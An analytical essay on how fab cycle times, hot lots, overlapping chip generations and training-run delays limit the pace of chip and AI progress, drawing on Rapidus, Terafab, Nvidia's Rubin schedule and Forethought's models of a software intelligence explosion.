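*Up and Running with Rapidus* (Koike, 2025) gives 120 days as the standard time for a lot in a conventional fab and 50 days for a "super hot" lot. The figures come from research by Rapidus, where Koike is chief executive. They are plausible, because machines probably spend 34 to 48 of the 120 days working on the lot.

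Priority moves the waiting to other lots. In the earlier model of a single machine, with V equal to 1, let h be the share of the machine's available time that hot lots use. The average waits are

hot lot: u × t/(1 − h)

ordinary lot: u × t/((1 − h)(1 − u)).

A hot lot waits for the job already on the machine and any hot lots ahead of it, while an ordinary lot waits for everything ahead of it and for hot lots that arrive later and overtake it. The table uses one-hour jobs and 90% utilisation. Under these conditions, every lot would wait nine hours if none had priority.

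| Share of lots that are hot | Wait for a hot lot (hours) | Wait for an ordinary lot (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 32.1 |
| 100% | 9.0 | – |

The average wait over all lots is nine hours in every row. When 5% of lots are hot, ordinary lots wait only about 25 minutes longer. When 80% are hot, the hot lots often queue behind each other and ordinary lots wait more than a day. If every lot is hot, the priority doesn't shorten the wait for any of them.

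Real hot lots can cost more than the model's estimate. For the most urgent ones, a fab may keep a machine idle until the lot arrives, or run a furnace partly empty. If a fab held a machine idle for 15 minutes before each of 1,500 steps, it would lose 375 machine-hours. At the earlier figure of $500 an hour, that is $187,500, or $7,500 for each of 25 wafers. Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000, so the idle time alone would add 25% to 38%.

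A company waiting to debug an AI chip would gladly pay that. Bring-up needs only a few lots, and a fab processing thousands can rush those with little effect on the rest. Cutting the time in the fab to 50 days shortens a pass from 194 to 215 days to between 124 and 145. Rushing lots can't speed up volume production much because it needs too many wafers.

### Batches and single wafers

Rapidus wants to cut both the time all its lots spend waiting and the raw process time. Its main method is to process wafers one at a time at every step. Large chipmakers already do this for printing and etching, but they process wafers in batches for steps such as oxidation, cleaning and annealing (heating), according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*.

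Processing wafers in batches makes them wait before and after the step. Suppose a furnace holds 100 wafers, or four lots, and a lot arrives every hour. The first lot waits three hours for the furnace to fill. When the furnace finishes, all four lots reach the next machine together, so three of them have to queue.

Even without furnaces, each wafer waits at every step for the rest of its lot. If each of ten steps takes one minute per wafer, a 25-wafer lot needs 25 minutes at each step and 250 minutes in total. A 13-wafer lot needs 130 minutes. If each wafer moved on as soon as it was ready, the first would finish after ten minutes and the 25th after 34.

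Smaller lots mean more boxes to move. In conventional fabs, the overhead vehicles can delay each other on their rails. Rapidus uses a grid on the ceiling, modelled on automated warehouses, so that vehicles can take different routes.

The idea dates back to at least 2000, when Koike published a simulation that Ishimaru (2024) presents in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*. The simulation appears to show that processing every wafer individually cuts cycle time by 40% with 25 wafers in a lot and by 60% with 13. Those cuts would shorten a 120-day cycle to 72 and 48 days. Rapidus promises 50 days for standard lots, so its target may depend on small lots as well as on single-wafer machines. The simulation predates 2nm processes by decades, and a fab can miss a simulated cycle time if its machines break down more often than in the simulation.

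Rapidus promises to fabricate hot lots in 15 days. Processing alone takes 34 to 48 days in a conventional fab, so Rapidus would have to shorten the processing as well as give these lots priority. A pass would then take 89 to 110 days, most of it packaging and test.

Ishimaru, a Rapidus executive, said in 2024 that a dedicated chip takes about three years from concept to shipment and that Rapidus aimed to halve this. Cutting fab time from 120 days to 50 in each of two passes would save less than five of the 18 months Rapidus needs to save. The rest would have to come from design, packaging or fewer respins. Rapidus is developing AI design tools with the software company Cadence, which they hope will make design up to twice as fast.

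Single-wafer processing could save more time by improving yield sooner. An engineer testing three values for each of four machine settings has 81 combinations to try. Every wafer in a furnace gets the same treatment, so this takes 81 loads, or 405 hours at five hours each. A machine that treats each wafer separately in five minutes could test them all in under seven hours. Futurum reports that new chips on advanced processes now take about a year after tape-out to reach a commercial yield, and that Rapidus hopes to return to the three to six months typical of older processes. If Rapidus succeeds, it would save six to nine months, compared with just over two months from a faster trip through the fab.

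### The first lot at Rapidus

Rapidus put its first lot into the fab on 16 June 2025. According to Koike, wafer processing took 12 days and 18 hours, and after testing the company had measurements from working transistors on 10 July, 24 days after the lot entered. Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025) mistakenly gives 12 days for the transistor results, which is the time for processing alone.

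The lot almost certainly did not contain complete processors. Koike showed a graph of current against voltage for transistors but did not disclose how many functional chips the prototype had produced, according to Bloomberg Government's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025). Engineers can measure current against voltage on simple test structures that need only the transistors and a little wiring.

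Rapidus has not published how many layers its lot went through, but the speed also suggests a partial chip. A full 5nm chip has about 81 masks. If the lot had gone through that many layers in less than 13 days, each would have taken under four hours, about five times faster than the 0.8 days per layer of the best conventional fabs. At 20 layers, each would have taken about 15 hours, which is much more believable for a new factory.

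The prototype lot also moved through a nearly empty fab, so its speed doesn't show how quickly Rapidus will work once the fab is processing thousands of wafers for customers.

### Objections and delays

The most common objection is that single-wafer machines process fewer wafers in a given time. One reader of the Tom's Hardware article gave the example of a cleaning bath that treats 24 wafers in 15 minutes. Treated one at a time for 15 minutes each, the same wafers would take six hours. To keep up with the bath, a single-wafer machine would have to finish a wafer every 37.5 seconds. A machine with eight chambers could do that if each wafer took five minutes, but it would cost more. If Rapidus bought too few machines, wafers would queue in front of them and the cycle time could increase, which is one of the risks that Tom's Hardware mentions.

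Speed also conflicts with the need to fill the fab. Rapidus plans to start at 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within about a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. By Little's law, a fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month has 100,000 wafers in process at a cycle time of 120 days and about 42,000 at 50 days. To stay at 50 days, Rapidus must keep enough spare capacity to stop the extra 58,000 wafers from building up, and that spare capacity makes each wafer more expensive.

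Rapidus expects customers to pay extra for faster fabrication. index.vn's *Japan backs a 74 year old CEO to push 2nm chip production* reports that Koike likens the planned surcharge to the higher fares on Japan's Shinkansen bullet trains. In February 2026, Koike said Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies, but none had yet signed a volume order. The company had not published a yield, and it had said its chips could cost about ten times as much as Japan's current mainstream ones. Much of that difference comes from the 2nm process itself.

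Bloomberg reported in November that Rapidus had also not yet made working SRAM cells, which it had planned to do by summer, according to 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026). SRAM is the fast memory inside a processor, and fabricating a processor quickly is no use if its SRAM doesn't work. Each SRAM cell consists of several transistors that have to match closely, so a fab can make good transistors and still fail to make good memory.

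Rapidus answered that it still intended to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028), according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026) reports that in December the company kept that target for standard chips but moved full production of high-end AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later. The reason was slow work on the more complex of two design kits, the files that designers need to use the process.

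The 50-day cycle time is still a target. Rapidus plans to validate its machines, transport and production control for fast turnaround in fiscal 2026, according to a company statement on Design & Reuse.

### Terafab and the one-building loop

Terafab is a joint project of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Musk announced it on 21 March 2026, with the goal of making enough chips each year to use one terawatt of power, 50 times what Musk said the whole industry produces. A smaller "advanced technology fab" in Austin, Texas, is meant to speed up chip development. *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* (Rumage, 2026) explains that engineers there would make masks, logic chips and memory, package and test the chips, then improve the masks and repeat the process. Musk called this "an incredibly fast recursive loop for improving the chip design".

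Musk knew of nowhere else with all these stages in one place, though parts of the plan are more common. *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy* (Li, 2026) describes a Rapidus plan that also combines design, wafer processing, packaging and test. Samsung makes its own masks, processors and memory.

Doing every step in one building would remove the shipping between companies and the customs checks, inspections and paperwork at each end. Suppose a pass includes three transfers: masks to the fab, wafers to the packaging plant and finished chips to the laboratory. If each takes two to five days (a guess), removing all three would save 6 to 15 days, or about 3% to 8% of the pass.

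| Arrangement | Days per pass |
|---|---|
| Separate sites | 194–215 |
| One building | 179–209 |
| One building, no queues in the fab | 93–137 |
| One building, 15-day hot lots | 74–104 |

Most of the time that could be saved comes from moving lots through the fab faster, which doesn't require putting fabrication, packaging and memory production in one building. A company that owns its fab can give its own lots priority wherever the packaging plant is, as Intel could with Cougar Point. Making memory in-house would prevent some late deliveries, but a company that buys memory can also guard against them by ordering early and keeping a stock.

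Doing the work in one building would help more with small changes. Suppose engineers change the top four wiring layers, use wafers that the fab paused before adding those layers, and test the chips with probes before packaging. Making and shipping the masks takes 11 days, finishing the wafers takes 8 to 12, and sending them to a laboratory takes 2 to 5, for a total of 21 to 28 days. In one building, the total would be 14 to 21 days. Musk's fast loop is therefore plausible for wiring changes, as long as engineers can find the fault and design the repair quickly. A change to the transistors would still require processing new wafers from the start.

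### The case against Terafab and its progress

Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* considers the full project highly unrealistic. It estimates that Terafab would need more than $4 trillion in total, more than 300,000 skilled workers, and 126 factories for logic alone. Those factories would need about 12,600 lithography machines, which would take ASML about 70 years to supply at its 2025 rate of 179 comparable machines a year.

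These objections apply only to the one-terawatt target. A single development fab needs far fewer machines and people, so it could work even if the rest of the plan failed. Tom's Hardware's other objection, that developing a leading process takes more than five years, applies to both the fab and the one-terawatt target. Development takes that long because engineers have to adjust hundreds of interdependent steps on real wafers, and money does little to speed that up. Tom's Hardware therefore doesn't expect chips from Terafab's own process before the 2030s. Intel joined the project in April, after that analysis appeared, and could shorten the wait if it provides a process that already works. Moving a process to a new factory still takes time, as Rapidus has found with the transistor design it licensed from IBM.

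Terafab is under construction. In August, Texas announced a first phase in Grimes County costing more than $16.8 billion (Hong, 2026, *Everything's bigger in Texas*). SpaceX has said its investment could eventually reach $119 billion. By late September, builders had poured concrete foundations and were clearing more land (Jin, 2026, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*).

*Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives 2027 as Terafab's target for test chips. Rapidus took 22 months from breaking ground in September 2023 to measuring its first transistors. At the same pace, a fab that broke ground in September 2026 would reach that point in mid-2028. Terafab could still meet the 2027 target by using a smaller fab or one of Intel's. Terafab's website gives no target for the length of a pass.

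### Older processes and printing without masks

A company that can accept an older process can get chips sooner without a faster factory. A 28nm chip has far fewer mask layers than a 2nm AI chip and takes about 40 days in the fab. With a week for the first masks and four to eight weeks for ordinary packaging and test, a pass takes 75 to 103 days, nearly four months less than for the 2nm chip.

Using an older process saves time but sacrifices performance. Two passes at 28nm would save nearly eight months. If new design ideas made chips 50% better each year, a design that started eight months later could be about 30% better. Moving from 28nm to 2nm improves a chip by much more than that, so the older process makes little sense for a general-purpose AI chip. It can make sense for a prototype that tests the logic, or for a specialised chip that gains enough from its design. Rapidus sacrifices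 less performance. Its density is reportedly similar to that of TSMC's 2nm process, but van Gerven points out that TSMC and Intel will have introduced newer processes by 2027, so Rapidus is counting on customers who value fast fabrication over the newest process.

Taalas, which AMD has acquired, takes specialisation very far by building a particular AI model into the chip's circuits. Futurum reports that Taalas can tape out a new chip every two months. That is the interval between sending designs to the fab, and each chip may take longer than two months to come back.

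Another option is to write the pattern directly onto the wafer with electron beams, which removes the wait for masks and their cost but is much slower than using a scanner. A multi-beam machine takes ten hours to write a mask, and a scanner shrinks the mask's pattern to a sixteenth of its area. At the same rate, writing an area of that smaller size on a wafer would take about 38 minutes, and a whole wafer would take about 50 hours, compared with 13 seconds for a scanner. The finer detail on a wafer would probably slow the beams further.

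Direct writing could still help with a few samples. For ten large chips, each layer would take just over six hours. Writing 80 layers would take about three weeks, longer than the 11-day wait for the first masks. But a change to the top four wiring layers needs only about eight patterns, which the machine could write in two days, saving roughly nine days.

### Savings and costs

| Approach | What it shortens | By how much | Price | Shown or promised |
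|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot lots in a conventional fab | Waiting for machines | From 120 days to 50, according to Rapidus | Longer waits for other lots and idle machines | In regular use, for a few lots at a time |
| Rapidus, standard lots | Waiting and processing | From 120 days to 50 | More machines and spare capacity | Promised; Rapidus has shown only a first lot in a nearly empty fab |
| Rapidus, hot lots | Waiting and processing | From 120 days to 15 | A surcharge, not yet public | Promised |
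| Terafab | Transport and handovers | About 6–15 days per pass | Over $16.8 billion for the first phase | Promised; under construction |
| An older process (28nm) | Number of layers and packaging time | Nearly four months per pass | Much lower performance and efficiency | Shown |
| Writing without masks | Waiting for masks | About nine days for a small wiring change | Too slow for volume production | The method works; the saving is an estimate |

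## Overlapping generations: Nvidia's yearly releases

Besides shortening each pass with hot lots and faster fabs, a company can start the next chip before it has finished the last one. Nvidia does this with its data-centre processors. Each generation takes about three years to develop, but the company plans to release one every year, so customers get a better chip each year however long it spent in the fab. This overlap is the best argument against treating fabrication as a limit on progress, because it makes new chips appear more often, but it does not let one chip benefit from another any sooner.

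### One release a year

Nvidia published a roadmap to 2027 in June 2024, when it first named the Rubin processor, and extended the roadmap to 2028 the following year, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026). The extended version scheduled Blackwell Ultra for the second half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*.

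| Generation | Planned release | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 2024 | On sale; production increased from late 2024, after the mask change |
| Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | On sale since 2025 |
| Rubin | 2026 | On sale since August 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | In development |
| Feynman | 2028 | In development |

By Little's law, applied here to chip designs instead of wafer lots, the number of generations in development equals the development time divided by the interval between releases. If each generation takes three years to develop and one is released every year, three are in development at once.

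Nvidia does not publish how long its chips take to develop, but three years is a reasonable estimate. Rubin was on the public roadmap 26 months before it shipped, and the company must have started work on it before that. Ishimaru of Rapidus also gave three years as the time a dedicated chip takes from concept to shipment.

Nvidia plans a new architecture every couple of years and an update to its AI processors every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026), so not every release is a new design. If each architecture takes three years to develop and a new one comes out every two, Nvidia has an average of 1.5 new architectures in progress, plus the updates.

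OpenAI is also developing overlapping generations of chips. In August 2026, while it was still qualifying its Jalapeño chip for production, OpenAI said its second generation was "deep in development" and a third was taking shape.

### Rubin from tape-out to shipment

Shan and colleagues date Rubin's tape-out to October 2025. Their account refers to the CoWoS package, however, and Nvidia had sent the chips themselves to TSMC earlier. On 22 August, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "taped out six brand new chips", as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Five days later, in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company said they were in the fab. (Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so most of its fiscal 2026 fell in 2025.)

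Nvidia's Rubin chip may have first taped out in June. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Denies Rubin Delay as AMD MI450 Spurs Redesign Speculation* (2025) cites a Fubon Research report that gave this date and predicted a second tape-out in late September or October. Fubon thought Nvidia was redesigning Rubin to compete with an upcoming AMD chip, and that the redesign would delay Rubin. Nvidia denied any delay.

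| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Nvidia names Rubin on its roadmap |
| June 2025 | First tape-out, according to Fubon |
| October 2025 | Tape-out of the package, according to SemiAnalysis |
| By 19 November 2025 | Nvidia has chips and is carrying out bring-up |
| 5 January 2026 | Nvidia launches the Rubin platform |
| Late February 2026 | First samples go to customers |
| Spring 2026 | Production of components increases |
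| August 2026 | Production shipments begin |
| December 2026 | Shipments exceed 1,000 racks a month |

Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) confirms that the first chips had arrived by 19 November. They can't have come from wafers started in October, at most seven weeks earlier, because a 3nm wafer probably spends at least 80 days in the fab. A June tape-out fits much better, since it allows about five months. The October tape-out could have been a design for packaging dies that TSMC was already making or the second version that Fubon expected, but Nvidia has not said which.

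Nvidia therefore took ten months to get from tape-out to the first production shipments by SemiAnalysis's date, or 14 by Fubon's. OpenAI planned on 13 months from the same package milestone to first deployment for Jalapeño. Nvidia's ten months looks fast by comparison, but Nvidia had a head start if the dies were already in the fab.

Bring-up accounted for much of this time. Customers received samples about three months after Nvidia reported having chips, according to Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Production shipments began about six months after that, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Part of the wait may have been for memory. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, quotes an estimate that trouble qualifying a new type of memory, mainly at the supplier SK Hynix, delayed mass production of Rubin systems from June to September.

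Production then grew quickly. Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). By December, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, each with 72 processors, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Production grew this fast partly because Nvidia kept Rubin's racks compatible with Blackwell's, so its suppliers and customers already knew how to build and install them.

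Nvidia planned a new rack, called Kyber, for Rubin Ultra. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis report that Kyber is delayed by more than 12 months. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* attributes the delay to trouble manufacturing the circuit boards, and adds that Nvidia has dropped a more powerful version of Rubin Ultra. Nvidia replied only that its roadmap was intact. It could still release Rubin Ultra in 2027 in the current rack, so it may keep to its yearly releases, but with a smaller improvement than planned.

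### The price of three generations at once

A company that finished each chip before starting the next would release one every three years. To release one every year, it has to do three times as much work each year. It needs enough people to staff every stage all the time, but not necessarily three complete teams, because architects who finish their work on one chip can start on the next while verification engineers take over the first.

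Each generation also includes more than one chip. Nvidia (2026) launched Rubin as a platform of six new chips designed together, including a general-purpose processor, networking chips and the AI processor. With three such generations in development at once, Nvidia could be working on up to 18 chips, though an update like Rubin Ultra can reuse some of the previous year's chips.

In February 2026, Nvidia put its yearly research and development budget at nearly $20 billion. A company with one release a year may spread the cost of each generation over three years, but its yearly spending on the overlapping generations adds up to the full cost of one. Nvidia's budget also covers graphics cards, automotive chips and a great deal of software, so a generation costs it less than $20 billion.

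Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, rose to $9.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, from $5.8 billion a year earlier, according to the company's results. In August, the company had raised its forecast for the year's growth in these expenses from the low 40s to the low 50s per cent, citing a wider range of products and more use of AI tools. Revenue grew faster, so operating expenses fell from 10% of revenue to 8%.

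Nvidia can easily afford to overlap generations, since Rubin's first quarter of sales matched a year's research budget. A start-up whose first chip is still in the fab has no sales from it to pay for a second, so it has to wait or raise the money before anyone knows whether the first chip works.

Yearly releases also give each chip less time as the newest product. This has cost Nvidia less than it might have, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply. Its older Hopper processors still brought in about $2 billion in their thirteenth quarter.

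### Writing software before the chip exists

Work can also overlap within a generation. A new processor needs a driver, the program through which an operating system controls it, and compilers and libraries that let other programs use it. If programmers waited for the first chips before writing this software, the work would come after fabrication and add to L, the time after tape-out.

Programmers can start with a functional model, an ordinary program that gives the same results as the planned chip but does not reproduce its timing. The model can be ready before the RTL, and programmers use it to check that their compiler produces correct instructions.

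Once the RTL works well enough, engineers load it into an emulator and connect the emulator to an ordinary server. The driver on the server then sends commands to the same control registers, and gets the same responses, as it will with the finished chip. This tests the hardware as well as the software, since a failure may come from a mistake in either the driver or the chip, and the team can still fix either one before tape-out. By the time the first chips arrive, the driver should mostly work, so it is less likely to be the cause when something fails.

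The emulator's low speed limits what programmers can test. A driver that takes 500 million cycles to start is ready in about eight minutes, but longer tests can take days. Software for a full rack is even harder to test in advance because its speed depends on how 72 processors exchange data.

For this reason, a lot of tuning happens after customers have the chips. Nvidia reported in February 2026 that software improvements had made its GB200 Blackwell racks, which had been out for nearly a year, up to five times faster within four months. Even as a best case, this suggests that the software was far from finished at release.

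Shan and colleagues think Rubin's software was also immature in August 2026, because Nvidia had not let them run and publish benchmarks as OpenAI had. That is weak evidence, since a company may have other reasons to withhold results. Programs written for Nvidia's older chips also run on its new ones, so each generation starts with years of working code, whereas OpenAI had to write Jalapeño's software from scratch.

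### When a lesson comes too late

When chip generations overlap, engineers can't apply everything they learn from one generation to the next. Suppose a company starts a new generation every 12 months and each follows the same schedule. The team freezes the RTL in month 18, tapes out in month 22, receives the first chips in month 27 and ships the product in month 36. The gaps of five months from tape-out to first chips and 14 months from tape-out to shipment roughly match Rubin's, if Rubin first taped out in June.

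The table shows how the company's engineers can use what they learn when generation A's chips arrive in month 27.

| Generation | Months since it started | What the engineers can still change | Ships in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | Firmware, or the wiring in a respin | 36 |
| B | 15 | Details, because the RTL freeze is three months away | 48 |
| C | 3 | Anything | 60 |

Engineers can still widen a wire in B if they learn that a circuit needs it. But if they learn that the chip has the wrong balance of memory and computing power, B's architects will have made the same choice months ago, and customers will have to wait for C, which ships 33 months after the engineers learned the lesson.

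Some problems show up only when customers run the chip in their data centres. If A's customers find one in month 39, three months after shipment, B's first chips are just reaching the laboratory. C is 15 months into development and can still take small changes, but a change of architecture has to wait for D, which ships in month 72.

Releasing chips more often does not help. If the company started a generation every six months, it would have six in progress at once. The first to benefit fully from the lesson in month 27 would be the one started in month 24, which would still ship in month 60. The only difference is that three generations, instead of one, would come out in between without the full benefit.

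Nvidia's dates suggest a similar pattern. It had its first Rubin chips by November 2025. If Rubin Ultra follows Rubin's schedule a year later, it taped out around the middle of 2026, so engineers had about seven months to apply what they learned from those chips. That is enough time for small changes but very little for a new architecture. Feynman, due in 2028, could benefit much more. Manufacturing lessons can be applied later in the design process because they mainly affect the layout. Nvidia finished Blackwell's mask change about ten months before Rubin's reported first tape-out, so it had time to avoid the same mistake in Rubin.

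OpenAI may have had less chance to apply lessons from its first generation, Jalapeño, to its second, which was already deep in development three months after the first Jalapeño chips arrived.

### Growth with a delay

The delay matters most if better chips help engineers design better chips, which already happens to some extent. In February 2026, Huang said Nvidia's engineers were widely using GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model trained on Blackwell systems. Nvidia also says that Samsung computes mask shapes up to 20 times faster using Nvidia's software and processors.

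A simple equation shows how a delay affects such a loop. Let x(t) be the capability of chips at time t, and suppose that the rate of improvement depends on capability L years earlier:

x′(t) = r · x(t − L).

Here x′(t) is how fast capability is rising, and r is research productivity, the improvement a given level of capability produces per year. L is now the delay round the whole loop, not just the time after tape-out. The equation allows for complete overlap, in which companies start new designs all the time and each day's work raises capability L years later.

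With no delay, capability would grow at a rate of r per year. With a delay, today's improvements come from work done with older and weaker chips. If capability grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(gL) when that work was done, so

g = r / e^(gL).

Growth holds itself back because g is on both sides. The faster chips improve, the further the chips that did the design work lag behind the ones now coming out. Multiplying both sides by L·e^(gL) gives gL · e^(gL) = rL. The Lambert function, W, solves equations of this form, since W(z) is the number w for which w · e^w = z. The growth rate is therefore

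g = W(rL)/L.

With a delay of one year, raising research productivity r from 1 to 10 to 100 per year raises the growth rate g from 0.57 to 1.75 to 3.39 per year. A hundredfold gain in productivity therefore makes growth only about six times faster. When r is 100, capability grows about 30-fold each year, so today's improvements come from work done with chips about one-thirtieth as capable as current ones. Dividing 100 by 30 gives roughly the growth rate of 3.39.

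Unlike Amdahl's law, this equation sets no ceiling on the speedup. Growth keeps rising with r, but more and more slowly. Another tenfold increase in r, to 1,000, would raise growth from 3.39 to 5.25. Sixfold faster growth is still a huge change, since it cuts the time capability takes to double from 15 months to two and a half.

### If the delay itself shrinks

A one-year delay is optimistic for chips. Blackwell systems had been on sale for nearly a year when Huang described engineers using a model trained on them. If the model helps with the last checks on a chip that is about to tape out, the chip might ship 14 months later, about two years after Blackwell. If it helps architects plan a new generation, that chip ships three years later, about four years after Blackwell. The next table gives annual growth rates for several delays, including one in the middle of this range.

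| Delay (L) | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 | Effect of a hundredfold rise in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.42 | 4 times faster |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.75 | 3.39 | 6 times faster |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 2.65 | 5.72 | 8 times faster |
| 0.1 years (5 weeks) | 0.91 | 5.67 | 17.5 | 19 times faster |
| None | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 times faster |

Whether doubling r or halving the delay raises growth more depends on how productive research already is. When r is 1 and the delay is one year, doubling r raises growth by 50% and halving the delay raises it by 24%. When r is 100, doubling r raises growth by only 16%, while halving the delay raises it by 69%. So the more AI speeds up design, the more a company gains from a faster fab or a shorter bring-up.

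If AI makes research ten times more productive and also cuts the delay to a tenth, growth is exactly ten times faster. In the table, it rises from 0.57 (r = 1, one year) to 5.67 (r = 10, 0.1 years). Better tools can shorten the design and debugging parts of the delay this way, but not the weeks that machines spend processing wafers.

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The equation assumes that improvements never get harder to find, which makes growth too fast. Its assumption that every improvement has to wait for new chips has the opposite effect. Nvidia's fivefold gain on its GB200 racks, for example, came from software alone, and a company can install new software on existing chips within days.

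Even a small share of undelayed progress makes a big difference. Suppose a tenth of the improvement depends on current capability and the rest on capability a year earlier:

x′(t) = 0.1r · x(t) + 0.9r · x(t − 1).

Growth is then 0.60 per year when r is 1, 2.10 when r is 10 and 10.0 when r is 100, so the hundredfold gain makes growth 17 times faster instead of six times. At the highest productivity, nearly all the growth comes from the tenth that doesn't have to wait. Growth could continue at that rate only if software improvements kept producing large gains on the same hardware, and a program can't run faster than the chip's circuits allow.

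## Training runs as a fixed delay: Forethought's retraining calculation

Many improvements to AI software have to wait for a training run. A developer makes its main choices before the run starts and can't test the finished model until months later, so training could delay AI research much as fabrication delays chip development.

### What a run has in common with a pass through the fab

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each step of training, called a gradient step, processors measure how badly the model predicts a batch of text and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so the steps have to happen in order, like the cycles of a chip simulator, but thousands of processors can share the batch within a step.

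| For a chip | For an AI model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Small trial models | A simulator copies the chip's logic exactly but slowly; a trial model is quick but only resembles the full one |
| Tape-out | Launch of the run | A developer can still change some choices after launch |
| Fabrication | Training run | Extra processors can speed up a run already under way |
| Bring-up and validation | Evaluation | Evaluation can start before the run ends |
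| Metal-layer respin | Post-training | Nearly every model gets post-training, whether or not it has a fault |
| Full respin | Retraining from scratch | Retraining needs no new physical parts |

### Three feedback loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares the delays. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement: writing better AI software, designing better chips and, with robots, building more chip factories.

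| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into fabs and many months to print the chips | About 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | About 80% | 10^5 times, using energy captured on Earth |

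A loop accelerates if doubling the work put into it more than doubles the result, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. Of the three loops, software has the shortest delay but is the least likely to accelerate without help from the others.

Nvidia's Rubin took up to 14 months from tape-out to shipment. In that time, a developer could complete four three-month training runs one after another. Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, most of the early progress would probably come from software.

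### Five doublings become six

Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, examines the software delay. In a software intelligence explosion, AI does all the research on AI software, and progress keeps accelerating without more or better chips.

The first of Davidson's two calculations is analytic. Let N be the number of times software must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. Ignoring retraining, his best guess for N is five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

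With retraining, each round of progress has two steps: improving the software and training a model with it. Suppose the first takes 12 months and the second three. After five doublings, the first step takes six months, but the round still takes nine because training is no faster. To halve the original 15-month round to 7.5 months, the developer also has to halve the training time. It can do this with a sixth doubling, by training an equally good model with half the computation instead of a better model with the same amount. N therefore rises from five to six.

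The effect on the whole explosion follows from a short sum. If the pace doubles every N doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before. If the first takes time T, infinitely many take

T / (1 − 2^(−1/N)).

| N without retraining | Total time | N with retraining | Total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0T | 2 | 3.4T | 71% |
| 5 | 7.7T | 6 | 9.2T | 19% |
| 20 | 29.4T | 21 | 30.8T | 5% |

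The middle row matches Davidson's estimate that acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters most in the most extreme scenarios, where progress would otherwise have accelerated fastest. (Software can't really improve without limit, so the total is best read as the time until it nears whatever limit exists.)

### From 5 months to 16

Davidson's second calculation uses spreadsheets and gives a much longer delay. It starts just after a developer spends 100 days and 10^29 arithmetic operations training a model that can do all AI research. Software then doubles about once a month, roughly ten times faster than in early 2025.

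In the spreadsheet with retraining, the developer uses half of its computing power to look for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the model. The model's ability depends on all the training it has had, with recent training counting for more because the algorithms are better. The first months therefore bring little improvement. In 60 days, half of the processors add only 30% as many operations as the original run. Even with the better algorithms, all the training to that point is worth only 1.6 times the original run. By day 200 it is worth 13 times the original run according to the note's table, although the text gives 100 times.

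In the spreadsheet without retraining, the model benefits from each new algorithm immediately. This is realistic for better prompts, better tool use and more efficient ways of running a model, and perhaps for some post-training. The next table gives the months until capability becomes infinite in each version.

| N | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
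| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In Davidson's main comparison, where N is three, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16, or to 10 if the first run took 30 days. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs become shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. Those improvements could well be large. Real progress would mix improvements that need retraining with ones that don't, so the time would probably fall between the two spreadsheets' estimates.

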